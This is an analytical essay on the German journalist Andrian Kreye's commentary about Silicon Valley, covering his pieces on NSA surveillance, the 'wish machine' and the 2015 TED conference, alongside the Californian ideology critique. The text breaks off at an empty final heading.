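# Andrian Kreye's writing on Silicon Valley and its ideology

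## Who Andrian Kreye is and what he was writing about

Andrian Kreye, born in 1962, is a German journalist who writes about Silicon Valley for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a national daily in Munich. In 2007 he took over the paper's feuilleton, its arts and ideas section, and since the autumn of 2020 he has been editor-at-large and a columnist. He is more interested in the people who run the industry and what they believe than in its products. He writes about how they picture the future, where they got that picture, and why Europeans find it so hard to follow. His main texts on the subject are newspaper commentaries from 2013 and 2014, a long report from the 2015 TED conference, and the book *Der Geist aus der Maschine* (2024), subtitled "a super-fast human history of the digital universe".

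### From *Tempo* to the Süddeutsche

Kreye covered other subjects before technology. He helped to found the magazine *Tempo* in Hamburg in 1985, and from 1987 to 2006 he was a correspondent in the United States for German publications and television stations. His biography on Edge, the website and circle of scientists, writers and founders that the literary agent John Brockman organises, also lists reporting from Bosnia, Colombia, Rwanda and Sudan, a book on minority cultures in America and another on New York before and after 11 September 2001. According to the profile *Andrian Kreye* from DLD, a Munich technology conference where he was still on stage in 2025, he watched digital life in America grow from a subculture of the 1980s into a political and social force. His job for almost twenty years was explaining Americans to Germans, and he still does roughly that when he writes about Google.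 Back in Munich he ran the feuilleton, sharing the job from 2015 to 2020 with Sonja Zekri, a former correspondent in Moscow and Cairo.

In October 2018 he published a book on artificial intelligence, *Macht euch die Maschinen untertan*. The title plays on the command in Genesis to subdue the earth, with machines in place of the earth. He gave a talk with the same title, *Macht Euch die Maschinen untertan* (2018), at TEDxMünchen on 18 November. Six days later the Süddeutsche printed his long report *Berührungspunkte* (2018) ("Points of Contact"), which is the best guide to what he thought about AI at the time.

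Kreye's piece begins in a conference room in Vancouver, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil tells about fifty invited guests that in the 2030s humans will connect their brains to an artificial intelligence in the cloud, and nobody objects. Kreye remarks that on the West Coast the prophets of AI are also the scouts for the next gold rush. He places Elon Musk, who warns that AI will wipe out humanity, at the other extreme, and hears echoes of the Book of Revelation in both men. He then goes to Rome to see what the technology can actually do. Four researchers there are teaching software to read eleventh-century handwriting from the Vatican archive, letter by letter, using characters labelled by 600 Italian school pupils.

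He concludes that the danger lies in systems that have one narrow task and cannot take context into account. Facebook and Twitter wanted their algorithms to connect people and keep them looking at the screen, and the algorithms promoted fear, hatred and malice because those emotions held people's attention longest.

That part of *Berührungspunkte* is more convincing than his confidence that computers will never reach human intelligence. He draws on philosophers such as Thomas Nagel, but the argument he takes from them is about consciousness, and a machine might match human thinking without being conscious. He also points out that electricity for a supercomputer that could do what a brain does on 20 watts would cost about a billion dollars a year, but that figure reflects a particular generation of hardware.

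In June 2019, the report won Kreye a Theodor Wolff Prize, the German newspaper industry's main award. The publishers' association BDZV wrote in *Theodor-Wolff-Preise 2019* that the jury particularly liked his deliberately calm approach to AI, which it considered untypical. Edge says he won for a series of articles he made with Brockman, but BDZV names only this report.

Several of these texts are free to read. The prize's anthology contains *Berührungspunkte* in full, and the TED report is on Edge in English. The site Watching America has a translation of Kreye's comment *Silicon Valley: Wish Machine* (2014). The 2024 book has a free sample. Much of his other work for the Süddeutsche is behind its paywall.

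### Why an arts section covers technology companies

A feuilleton is the part of a German-language newspaper that carries reviews of books, theatre and music, as well as essays on politics, science and technology. German editors have long used it for arguments about where society is heading. While a business reporter might ask whether Facebook is worth its share price, a feuilleton writer can ask what sort of person wants to connect everybody on earth and which older ideas that wish comes from.

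When Kreye opened the series with Edge in March 2019, he wrote in *The Overdue Debate* (2019) that the natural sciences and the humanities had to think together about machines that learn and make decisions, because the possibilities exceeded even the scientists' imagination. His first examples were the golem, Stanley Kubrick's *2001* and a German bestseller. In its standing note to the series, printed for instance with *Der Mensch ein Fehler*, the Süddeutsche Zeitung similarly argued that AI raises questions no discipline can answer alone.

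Over the following six months the feuilleton printed essays by the psychologists Steven Pinker and Alison Gopnik, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others, along with European replies. All the American essays came from *Possible Minds*, a collection that Brockman had edited and just published. Brockman is also a literary agent for science authors, and Kreye had been a guest at his dinners; in *The Overdue Debate* he describes his host as a mixture of King Arthur and Dorothy Parker. Kreye has access to that circle that few German reporters have, but he has it as a friend, which matters when reading what he writes about it. The series still included criticism of business. Brockman's own contribution revived the warnings of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, about the commercial exploitation of computing, and the inventor Daniel Hillis wrote about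 corporations as artificial intelligences that often act against people's interests.

A writer who treats companies as intellectual history can easily skip the duller question of whether ideas or revenue drive their decisions.

### The Californian ideology

*The Californian Ideology*, published in 1995 by the London media theorists Barbrook and Cameron, is the best-known attempt to describe the idea. They gave that name to a creed they saw spreading from the American West Coast, a blend of hippie ideals and free-market belief in which "everybody will be both hip and rich".

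Barbrook and Cameron begin in May 1969, when Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippies who had occupied People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 other people needed hospital treatment. Less than thirty years later, the heirs of both sides seemed to share a faith. Barbrook and Cameron attribute this to technological determinism, the belief that technology shapes society by itself. The left-wing heirs of the counterculture expected computer networks to become an "electronic agora", where everyone could speak without censorship and a gift economy would replace big business. The right expected an "electronic marketplace", where everyone could be an entrepreneur and the state would wither away. These societies are incompatible, but people who believed technology would bring about political change by itself didn't have to choose between them.

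The creed also suited the people who held it, the industry's skilled engineers and designers, whom the two authors call the "virtual class". They had good pay and a lot of freedom at work, but also fixed-term contracts and no security. The creed let them make sense of living by the market while feeling like bohemians.

Barbrook and Cameron found the creed's contempt for government its greatest contradiction. The American defence budget had subsidised successive generations of computers. IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the request of the Defense Department, during the Korean War. The internet depended almost wholly on federal money for its first twenty years, and unpaid hobbyists supplied much of the rest. When Japanese firms threatened to take over the microchip market, California's libertarian capitalists happily joined a state-sponsored cartel. The creed's hero was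 Thomas Jefferson, who championed the free and self-sufficient individual but owned nearly 200 slaves. Barbrook and Cameron saw a parallel in California, where the freedom of the virtual class depended on badly paid workers, many of them black or Hispanic, in chip factories, fields and private gardens.

This is strong history, and it refutes the claim that private enterprise built the digital world alone. It is a weaker argument against a more modest libertarian, who can accept that the state paid for the early internet and still want it to stay out from now on. Answering that libertarian required an example of a public network that worked. The paper offered Minitel, which the French state telephone company had launched in 1981 by giving terminals away, but conceded that Minitel's technology was dated.

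The essay was also written from a distance. Barbrook recalled in an interview, *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), that he and his co-author wrote it to promote a new master's course at the University of Westminster. They had no time for research in the Bay Area, so they worked from books, the net and the magazine *Wired*. The essay spread through nettime, a mailing list with a strongly European readership. Subscribers praised it for being anti-American, which made its authors uncomfortable, as they had taken care to praise California's do-it-yourself culture.

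Even so, the label has lasted. *Made in California* (Di Fabio, Dörr and Kowalski, 2022) collects German scholars' essays on Silicon Valley as a political ideology. Glickstein's 2025 report on the Bay Area during the AI boom reuses the old title, *The Californian Ideology*.

### What Kreye's readers were afraid of

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American intelligence service NSA, which exposed mass surveillance of telephone and internet traffic. Some of the data came from the large American platforms. To Germans who already disliked how much Google and Facebook knew about them, the companies and the American state now looked like parts of one problem. The publisher of *The Internet Revolution*, a reissue of the 1995 essay by Barbrook and Cameron, cited the NSA programmes as proof that Barbrook and Cameron had been right.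 That goes a little too far, because the disclosures support only their narrower point that the computer industry and the state had never really separated.

The feuilletons took this up quickly. On 5 July 2013 the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung opened its arts section with an essay by the American writer Rebecca Solnit on what technology companies were doing to San Francisco. The Dublin Review of Books' *Google that, mister!* includes an excerpt arguing that the firms hold our data, that they are becoming a completely uncontrollable power, and that someone must stop them. The subtitle of Keese's *Silicon Valley*, first published in 2014, referred to what was coming "our way" from the most powerful valley in the world. Der Spiegel put the heads of Apple, Google, Facebook, Yahoo and Uber on its cover as a "Weltregierung", or world government.

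In his report from TED, Kreye (2015) found that cover clumsy and its imagery close to a conspiracy theory. He wrote that Europeans treated copyright and privacy as non-negotiable values and called their resistance self-defence, while people in California called it protectionism. Both descriptions could be true, and newspapers had their own interest in copyright because their articles were part of what was at stake.

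In a 2014 article in Die Zeit headlined "Tal der Egomanen" ("Valley of the Egomaniacs"), Fred Turner, a Stanford scholar who studies the links between the counterculture and computing, told German readers why they felt threatened. He saw German resistance to Google Street View and the ride service Uber as a conflict about how people should live together, although from California it looked like a matter of business or national sovereignty. In his view, search engines, ride apps and social networks embody a particular notion of what people should want, which clashes with the civic ideals that had shaped West European life since 1945.

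Turner traces the Valley's extreme individualism to the local labour market and the commune movement. Drawing on the political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian, he describes engineers who change employers easily and professors who start companies on the side. Neither workers nor firms make long commitments, and people rely on their contacts for security. From 1965 to 1972, thousands of young Americans, most of them white and middle-class, founded between 2,000 and 6,000 communes. They thought that bureaucracy deformed people and that politics corrupted anyone who took part in it. They hoped that small technologies, from electric guitars to LSD, would bring them into a shared state of mind that would make government unnecessary. Someone with that background would probably see little need for regulations such as taxi licensing.

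This account is calmer than Barbrook and Cameron's, and in one respect more useful to a German reader, because the labour market gives people a practical reason to be individualists even if they have never thought about the sixties.

Nina Scholz sharply criticised such people in *In the Valley of Lies*, published in the left-wing weekly der Freitag in September 2015 (Scholz 2015). She told her readers that the Californian ideology was already part of their lives, from the Apple laptop to the holiday flat on Airbnb. She wrote that its leaders want nothing less than to save the world and choose their comparisons to match. She quotes the programmer Steve Dekorte: "Yes, Uber disrespected the law. So did Rosa Parks." Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, had invoked Gandhi against a New York rule on short lets.

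Her best pages are about work. In an economy of Uber drivers everyone is a business, so there is no protection against dismissal, no parental leave and no sick pay. Nobody can risk being in a bad mood either, because income depends on customers' ratings. She is less careful with numbers. She writes that women hold 53 percent of boardroom seats in the rest of the American economy, which is far too high for any count of company boards at the time.

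Scholz's charge of lying implies that the people she accuses know their claims are false. But she also calls them disciples and talks of their faith in technology, which suggests that they mean what they say. If they do, exposing them as frauds won't achieve much, and a critic has to explain why intelligent people find the promise convincing.

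## Two comments of 2013 and 2014: American surveillance and the "wish machine"

In June 2013 and July 2014 Kreye wrote two short comments for the Süddeutsche that are hard to reconcile. In the first he treats the mass of data about people as a threat, because the American state can look through it. In the second he credits the companies that collect the data with giving people what they want. Watching America published both in English above the German originals, but some of its translators' mistakes reverse Kreye's meaning.

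### A guest on the American internet

The first comment appeared on 7 June 2013, two days before Snowden made his name public. Little was certain yet, and in *The World — Only a Guest on the Internet* (2013) Kreye says only that the NSA seemed to have turned the net into a global surveillance apparatus. His main interest is the effect on the digital scene, whose members had built their self-image on their enthusiasm for the net's freedom and transparency. They had seen the internet as an unknown continent that a new generation was discovering and conquering. Kreye now sees an interrogation room with a table, two chairs and a huge mirror, through which some power follows the conversation. He doesn't explain the image, but a one-way mirror fits what had gone wrong with transparency, since the state could see the users without being seen.

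He thinks they had fair warning. Two years earlier, the internet critic Evgeny Morozov had shown in *The Net Delusion* how dictatorships could use the same openness to watch and persecute their citizens, and China, Iran and Syria had done so. Kreye had not expected it of the United States, whose State Department under Hillary Clinton had run programmes offering technological help to democratic movements in dictatorships. Until then, people had treated the suspicion that the United States did this too as material for conspiracy theories and Will Smith films.

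Kreye allows that there may be good arguments for surveillance. American officials said they had prevented a serious terrorist attack, though they withheld the details. They also argued that if the authorities may tap a drug dealer's telephone, they must be able to read email and chat now that hardly anyone makes phone calls. He replies that tapping one call is very different from a worldwide *Rasterfahndung*, a word German readers know from the 1970s, when the West German police hunted the Red Army Faction by searching whole databases for people who fit a profile. Software that raises an alarm at a keyword does not account for context. Any journalist who orders books on obscure subjects, he writes, knows how quickly a bookseller's recommendation program classifies him as a right-wing radical, an Islamist or a waltz fan.

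This argument is better than its comic example suggests. If a filter wrongly flags one person in ten thousand, a search through a billion people produces 100,000 false suspects. But the argument is only about mistakes, so it is no reason to object to a system that makes very few.

Kreye ends with the claim in his headline. The English version reads that the internet "is not global, but is still an American medium". Kreye actually wrote that it is still an American medium as well as a global one, which is more modest and easier to defend. He writes that the rest of the world is a guest there, and that guests are constantly watched and so had better behave.

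American law largely bears him out. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, allowed the government to target foreigners abroad without a court order for each of them, according to the Congressional Research Service in *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. The section lapsed in June 2026, but the surveillance continues because the responsible court had already certified it until March 2027, according to the American privacy group EPIC in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Thirteen years after Kreye's comment, one of the main disputes in Congress over renewing the section is whether agencies should need a warrant before they search the collected material for Americans' communications. People outside the United States who use American services remain within its scope, as *The restoration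 of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes.

The image of the guest is less exact about who is watching and how much. An agency that may target any foreigner does not necessarily watch all of them constantly. Later in June 2013 the Guardian reported, from Snowden's documents, that the British service GCHQ was tapping transatlantic cables, so at least one of the guests, Britain, was also watching.

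Kreye accuses only the American state. He names no technology company, and the only business in the comment is the anonymous bookseller.

### The wish machine

In "Wunschmaschine Silicon Valley", which the Süddeutsche published on 27 July 2014, he turns to the companies, prompted by Facebook's share price. That week investors valued the company at 138 billion euros (the English version has 138 million), and Kreye asks whether this is another bubble like the one that burst in March 2000. Facebook had looked weak for some time. It lost half its market value in the three months after its flotation in May 2012, according to Reuters Breakingviews' *Tech Mania 2.014* (2014), and many studies found young people leaving the network. In the same collection, the columnist Robert Cyran argued that this boom was less dangerous than the last because Google and Facebook had plenty of cash and were not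 overloaded with debt. Kreye drops the question of a bubble and writes that the digital economy is less about products than about the future, by which he means the future of people, not of markets.

He then makes a very large claim, that people's wishes have never driven an industry as strongly as they drive this one. Whatever reservations one has about Silicon Valley's power, he writes, its engineers have so far seldom worked against people. They don't make napalm, cigarettes or Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. He compares Hollywood's dream machine to Silicon Valley, which he calls a wish machine whose highest art is to recognise people's wishes before they do. The translator has the companies "show" people what they wish for, which loses the implication that the wishes already exist.

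Kreye adds that this shouldn't be too difficult, since the digital customer is much like a five-year-old child. The child has friends, has questions and likes to put a pretty toy in his pocket, and these correspond to the business models of Facebook, Google and Apple. The joke is good and fits the products, but it fits his argument less well, because few people believe that giving a five-year-old whatever he wants is the same as being good to him.

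Kreye explains how the machine came about with a short history of computing. Until the 1970s, computer scientists concentrated on mathematics and built ever faster and more complex calculating machines. Then researchers at places like the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center and the MIT Media Lab began to study machines less and people more. The computer was now to be *untertan* (subject) to everyone, not just to scientists and engineers. Kreye uses the word again in the title of his 2018 book. The home computer followed, with its mouse and cute icons, then the internet, then the smartphone. He calls every step a reaction to people's wishes and needs, but gives no evidence for this. Hardly anyone can have wished for a mouse before seeing one, so it is at least as likely that engineers invented these things before people wanted them. Kreye also leaves out the American government's funding, which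 Barbrook and Cameron had stressed.

Kreye writes that the people who run the companies are not evil in themselves but "the best and the brightest", usually from the top universities. Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates studied at Harvard, Sergey Brin and Larry Page at Stanford, and Jeff Bezos at Princeton. According to the English version, none of them ever finished college, but Kreye wrote only that they did not necessarily finish, and Bezos did graduate. Kreye does not mention that David Halberstam used "the best and the brightest" as the title of his 1972 book about the gifted advisers who led the United States into the Vietnam War, where American forces notoriously used napalm.

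According to Kreye, the founders' most important asset was that they fulfilled great wishes. He adds that they all had strong predatory instincts and used them to crush the competition. This concession weakens his claim about wishes. If people stay with a service because its owner has crushed its competitors, their staying is poor evidence of what they wish for.

Facebook's recovery is his main example, and it has the same problem. He thinks people's greatest wish is for the computer to disappear and leave only its usefulness behind. American rules force a company to be candid when it goes public, so Facebook had to admit in its prospectus that users were moving to mobile devices, where its service was too clumsy for them and too ineffective for advertisers. It quickly rebuilt its app as a sequence of neat tiles, some of them paid for, and bought successful mobile apps such as WhatsApp and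 Instagram. Kreye calls this foresight, but anyone who had left Facebook for Instagram was now a customer of the same company again, which looks at least as predatory as it does farsighted.

### Leaving out the insurers, the banks and the secret services

Halfway through the comment, Kreye admits that some people find all this creepy. He writes that digital profiles have become so precise that insurers can calculate when we will fall ill long before we know it ourselves, banks when we will go broke, and secret services when and where we will commit a crime. A year earlier, he had complained that software took him for a waltz fan. Some systems can be accurate while others make mistakes, but these are different worries, and he never connects them.

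Kreye's whole argument depends on the next sentence, which says that the digital industry can give people exactly what they want, if one leaves aside insurers, banks and secret services. The English translation has "In addition to the insurance companies, banks and intelligence agencies", which includes these groups among those who get what they want, whereas the German excludes them.

This exception is enormous, because the secret services were the entire subject of his 2013 comment. Here he sets them aside in half a sentence and doesn't return to them. His conclusion is therefore nearly a tautology, since almost any industry looks benign if its worst uses are excluded.

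One can defend Kreye by separating what the companies intend from what others do with their data, since napalm is designed to burn people and a social network is not. That is a reasonable way to judge the character of engineers, which Kreye is about to do, but it doesn't work for the industry as a whole. Under Section 702, American agencies can require communications and cloud providers to hand over foreigners' emails and other messages, so whatever a company stores to serve its users is also available to any agency with the power to demand it.

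Kreye is lenient toward advertisers too. He writes that most users didn't mind the paid tiles, since Facebook knew enough about them to choose advertisements that suited them. But Facebook and Google earn most of their money from advertisers, who pay in the hope of changing what people want.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

In June 2014, some weeks before Kreye's comment, the journal PNAS published an experiment that Facebook had carried out on 689,003 of its users, whose only consent was their general agreement to its data policy. Strong protests led the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, to add a warning, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but that its methods may not have fully respected the principle of informed consent.

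Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, wanted to know whether people catch emotions from what they read online. For a week in January 2012 they altered the News Feed, the ranked selection of friends' posts that users see. The software left out some posts with positive words for one group and some with negative words for another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Each group had a control group, for which the software left out a matching share of posts at random. A word-counting program then analysed the more than three million posts that the participants wrote.

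When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these changes is one word in a thousand. Kramer and colleagues conceded that the effects were small, but estimated that even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

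The experiment shows that Facebook could slightly change how people behaved by choosing what they saw, but it doesn't prove that the company creates wishes. Counting words cannot show whether people felt sadder or only matched the tone around them, and nobody measured what they wanted. Kramer explained afterwards that his team cared about the product's emotional effect but had also worried that friends' negativity might keep people from visiting Facebook, as The New York Times reported in *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014). The results were useful for addressing that worry, because people with fewer positive posts in their feed wrote roughly 3 percent less.

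A company that studies what keeps people coming back learns about their habits, which may have little to do with their wishes. Kreye does not mention the experiment, although the outcry over it had begun only about four weeks earlier. By 2018, in his long report on AI, he was criticising the platforms' pursuit of attention himself.

### The internet people always wanted

At the end of the comment, Kreye predicts that mobile phones will be a bridge to wearable devices, of which Google's data glasses were a clumsy first attempt. He expects the decisive step to be the Internet of Things, the connection of everyday objects to the network. He cites a Cisco forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020, whose main purpose will be to recognise and fulfil people's wishes.

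The forecast goes back to Cisco's chief futurist, Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, who included phones and tablets in his count. He started with 500 million connected devices in 2003 and applied a finding that the internet doubles in size every 5.32 years. But that calculation gives about 4.6 billion devices for 2020. Getting near 50 billion requires starting from 12.5 billion in 2010, a figure for which Evans cites Cisco itself.

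The world had 21.7 billion connected devices at the end of 2020, including phones and computers, according to IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020). Cisco (2020) itself counted only 18.4 billion for 2018. Evans told IEEE Spectrum for *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016) that he had lowered his forecast to 30 billion. In the same article, Janna Anderson, who had surveyed more than 1,600 experts on the subject, said that people who market the technology are more likely to make enthusiastic predictions about it. Cisco sells networking equipment, and Kreye repeats its forecast without comment.

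He is also wrong about what the devices are for, which matters more than their number. Evans writes about sensors in the ears of cattle and about networks that would give authorities in India "more information and control" over leaks and the theft of electricity. A system that catches a household stealing power fulfils the utility's wishes. According to IoT Analytics' *State of enterprise IoT* (2026), 45 percent of the 21.1 billion Internet of Things devices in use at the end of 2025 were enterprise connections. The count excludes phones and computers.

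Kreye writes that the wish machine will be the internet people always really wanted, and that anyone who minds how well it knows him is then also at the mercy of his own wishes. It is hard to tell whether he means this as a warning or is resigned to it. In the 2013 comment, the user had to behave because he was a guest in somebody else's house, and now his own desires keep him there. But Kreye's claim is true only if nobody can use the service without being profiled. A person can want to see pictures of a friend's children without wanting an insurer to learn anything from it. A legislature can decide whether companies may make profiling a condition of using the service, and Germans who wanted Google and Facebook regulated were asking for decisions of that kind.

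## The 2015 report from TED: Gates, Bezos and the Edge dinner

Kreye's fullest account of what Silicon Valley believes appeared in the Süddeutsche on 27 March 2015. He had been in Vancouver for TED, a conference where scientists, designers and activists give short talks to an audience that includes some of the richest people in technology. In 2014 he had written that the industry's engineers give people what they wish for. Kreye (2015) looks at what the founders want for themselves, and asks whether anyone can both build an economic empire and make the world a better place.

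Kreye can write about Silicon Valley from Canada because he now considers it a state of mind rather than a place. He says it has gripped Seattle, Texas, Brooklyn, Berlin, Tel Aviv and Seoul as well as the Bay Area. This makes his claims harder to check, since an engineer in Palo Alto who doesn't share that state of mind presumably doesn't count as part of Silicon Valley.

### Bill Gates and the Ebola clinic

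Kreye begins with a replica of an Ebola clinic that Gates had put up in three tents in the convention centre. In the first tent, visitors put on a protective suit with boots, gloves and a mask. In the second, they tried a doctor's routine tasks by stacking Jenga blocks, preparing a drip and sorting M&Ms, and were surprised at how hard it was. In the third, they got their shoes back. Kreye writes that reality, seen from Silicon Valley, is a faraway and exotic place, so Gates had to bring some of it along.

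The scene is funny and a little unfair. Gates's team hoped that the engineers and designers in the audience would find ways to improve such clinics, the Boston broadcaster GBH (2015) reported. His employees had already helped reduce the heat inside the suits. According to Lashinsky (2015), in *Bill Gates on a global epidemic*, people who normally worked on keeping vaccines cool joined the effort, which led to a vest with ice packs. The work could seem strange to doctors as well as rich technologists. TED's *How we treat Ebola* (2015) describes an emergency doctor from California who reached Liberia in 2014 without training in any of the medical protocols and learned them on site.

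Kreye portrays Gates as the classic nerd, awkward and slightly absent-minded, who wears a pink V-neck sweater and rocks from one foot to the other when he talks about something he knows well. Gates warns that Ebola will remain a danger but promises that "we will be better prepared" next time. Kreye finds this reassuring and envies the state of mind of a man who obviously considers nothing impossible.

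Others who heard Gates that week found him more alarming. TED reported that he said on stage, "We're not ready for the next epidemic", and Lashinsky noted that he cited a model in which a flu like that of 1918 killed 33.3 million people in less than a year. Gates wanted a reserve corps of health workers, cooperation with armies and "germ games" to practise for an outbreak. These are mostly jobs for governments, so he is an odd figure to open an essay about people who supposedly want less government.

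Kreye also reports that there will be vaccines in about twenty years. That summer, a trial in Guinea showed that an Ebola vaccine created by Canadian government scientists worked.

### Rocket engines and a jump from the stratosphere

Kreye then reverses his opening line, writing that Silicon Valley is the exotic place when seen from Europe. His example is Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, describing his expedition to raise the engines of Apollo 11 from the Atlantic. Bezos's team had spent three weeks recovering enough parts for two engines from a depth of three miles, according to Archaeology's *Apollo Returns from the Abyss* (2013). Kreye finds Bezos's enthusiasm both infectious and disconcerting. He also mentions other rich men with space companies and Alan Eustace, a Google executive who had gone up to the stratosphere under a balloon the previous October and jumped in a spacesuit, breaking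 the altitude record.

Kreye writes that people at TED talk about plagues and poverty as problems to solve, about space and the oceans as virgin soil to conquer, and even about death as something less to be feared. He likes this boyish excitement, but warns that these people can afford to change the world according to their ideas. The warning fits some of his examples better than others. Salvaging an old engine has little effect on other people, and a jump from a balloon endangers mainly the jumper. Their confidence matters to others when it shapes something those others depend on, such as a search engine or a country's malaria programme.

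### A dinner without ties

The essay centres on the dinner Brockman gave on 18 March. Kreye counts two dozen guests in a side room of an upscale seafood restaurant. They include Larry Page of Google, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, Marissa Mayer of Yahoo, the singer Peter Gabriel, the architect Bjarke Ingels and Stewart Brand, an intellectual from the counterculture era. The wine is excellent but unpretentious, and nobody wears a tie or jewels. Kreye finds none of the limousines and bodyguards of Washington, the glamour of Hollywood or the excesses of Wall Street. He can't tell whether success came too fast for such things or these people rejected them.

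For some of them it was certainly a choice. The investor Peter Thiel thought overdressed entrepreneurs were salesmen hiding a weak product, according to *Tomorrowland* (Schulz, 2015), a cover story that Der Spiegel had just published. Shaw (2018), in the journal Internationale Politik, calls hoodies and black polo necks the founders' trademarks. Viewpoint Vancouver's *The Billionaire’s Dinner* (2015) reprints part of a New York Times report on the yearly round of events for the very rich, including this dinner. It suggests that anger about inequality had made flashy spending unfashionable, and that the rich now wanted to be seen only by one another.

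Kreye doesn't mention the event's nickname, the "Billionaires' Dinner", which Edge (2015) used on its own page. One of Edge's photographs shows him in a group with the art collector and investor Jean Pigozzi, the Mexican businessman Ricardo Salinas, Stavros Niarchos of a Greek shipping family, and Page. Kreye names the inventors, artists and thinkers but leaves out the guests who were simply rich, which makes the dinner seem more intellectual than it was.

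Attending the dinner let Kreye see that the guests were cheerful and informal, which is a useful correction for readers who imagined a conspiracy. But he quotes nothing that anyone said there, and he describes the food in more detail than the guests' beliefs.

He also doesn't say who paid. BuzzFeed News found in Edge's tax filings that foundations linked to the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein gave $638,000 of the almost $857,000 that Edge received in donations from 2001 to 2017. Epstein's last recorded gift, $30,000, came in 2015, and the dinner that Kreye attended was the last of its kind. BuzzFeed News doesn't place Epstein at that dinner, and there is no sign that Kreye knew about the money. Still, asking who paid is easier for a reporter who isn't a friend of the host.

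Evgeny Morozov, the internet critic whom Kreye had cited in 2013, turned down invitations to these dinners, although Brockman's agency represented him too. He recalled in The New Republic's *Jeffrey Epstein’s Intellectual Enabler* that he had also stopped answering Edge's annual question because Brockman insisted that contributors avoid politics. If the same rule applied at the dinners, a reporter there would have learned little about the guests' views on taxes.

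### Thoreau, Friedman and Manifest Destiny

Kreye explains the state of mind by its ancestry. He writes that people everywhere see Silicon Valley as the technocratic but true heir to San Francisco's counterculture, with its utopias and its socialist leanings, and he calls this misleading. He names three other ancestors:

- Henry David Thoreau, the nineteenth-century writer who lived alone in a cabin and went to jail for refusing to pay a tax. Kreye traces American libertarianism back to him.
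- David Friedman, son of the economist Milton Friedman and a leading advocate of anarcho-capitalism, the view that private contracts should replace the state altogether.
- Manifest Destiny, the belief that the United States was meant to expand across the continent, which Americans later extended to spreading their ideas over the rest of the globe.

Kreye writes that Silicon Valley, following its own Manifest Destiny, has already conquered the earth with hardware and software and now wants space, the seas, "every single minute in man's life" and every cell of the body.

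Kreye's scenes best support the part about conquest, since Bezos and Eustace do talk like explorers. But this resemblance is weak evidence that their thinking descends from Manifest Destiny. Kreye himself mentions that Eustace broke the record of Felix Baumgartner, an Austrian, whose jump from a balloon can be explained without Manifest Destiny. Kreye offers no scene to support the claim about minutes and cells.

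Nobody in the essay argues for anarcho-capitalism either. Gates wants governments to do more. Bezos says that the Apollo programme, run by the government agency NASA, inspired his ambitions, and the engines he salvaged still belong to the agency. Kreye could have found better evidence in the magazine he was about to criticise. Schulz quotes a 2009 essay in which Thiel hopes for someone who will build "the machinery of freedom", which is also the title of Friedman's best-known book. Thiel had given half a million dollars to an institute that plans floating cities. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's research laboratory, told Schulz that rules exist to cement existing structures and that "We are trying to circumvent them." Even this shows only that some powerful people held such views, and a company that ignores taxi regulations may just want to make money.

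Kreye gives no evidence for including Thoreau, who fits badly with the other two. Thoreau refused to pay his tax in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico, which was fought in the spirit of Manifest Destiny and brought California into the United States. Friedman's ideas are just as hard to reconcile with westward expansion, which depended on the federal army and grants of public land. People can hold beliefs that clash, as Barbrook and Cameron had argued about an earlier Californian mixture, but Kreye doesn't explain what holds these beliefs together, as Barbrook and Cameron did for theirs.

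The hippies also read Thoreau, so one line of influence from him to the computer industry runs through the counterculture. Turner (2014) had described it in Die Zeit three months earlier, noting that a good number of the communes were in Silicon Valley itself. Kreye is right that the hippies' contempt for government was not socialism, but that is a reason to describe the counterculture more accurately, not to leave it out. He leaves it out even though Brand was among the guests that evening.

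### The "world government" on the cover

Kreye objects to the picture on Der Spiegel's "Weltregierung" ("world government") cover, which shows the five company heads advancing like the villains of an action film. He counts three Jews, a gay man and a blonde, and asks whether this is really the new world conspiracy. A German magazine that accuses Jews of secretly ruling the world, even by accident, repeats one of the oldest antisemitic fantasies, and he hopes the prejudice was unintended.

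This is fair to the cover but not to the article, which Kreye ignores. Schulz reaches much the same conclusions as Kreye. He too finds libertarianism behind the Valley and warns against swinging between "hysterical euphoria and panic-driven pessimism", though he still counts the hippies among the Valley's influences. He also lists Noam Chomsky, who is on the far left, with Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek as a source of the Valley's libertarianism, which suggests that names are easily added to such lists.

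Kreye gives both the European term, "self-defence", and the Californian one, "protectionism", without choosing between them. The Californian view was also held elsewhere in America. Schulz quotes President Obama, who had said a few weeks earlier, "We have owned the Internet", and claimed that American companies had perfected it in ways others couldn't match.

Kreye rejects the usual German responses too. He calls cultural pessimism intellectually convenient and says the same thinking can lead to conspiracy theories. He grants that the digital monopolies seem to regard rights, laws and taxes as annoyances, but suggests one could also compare their triumph to the spread of democracy over the past hundred years. The comparison is strange because Google's users, unlike citizens of a democracy, have no vote.

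Kreye concludes that the truth lies in the middle, and uses Chris Urmson, who ran Google's work on self-driving cars, as an example. When Urmson talks about the failings of human drivers, Kreye writes, one can detect a whiff of eugenics or take his remarks as proof that machines will serve mankind. The first reading is far-fetched, because Urmson's wish to replace drivers has nothing to do with deciding who should be born. A midpoint between a bad reading and a good one also isn't necessarily true.

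### Morozov and solutionism

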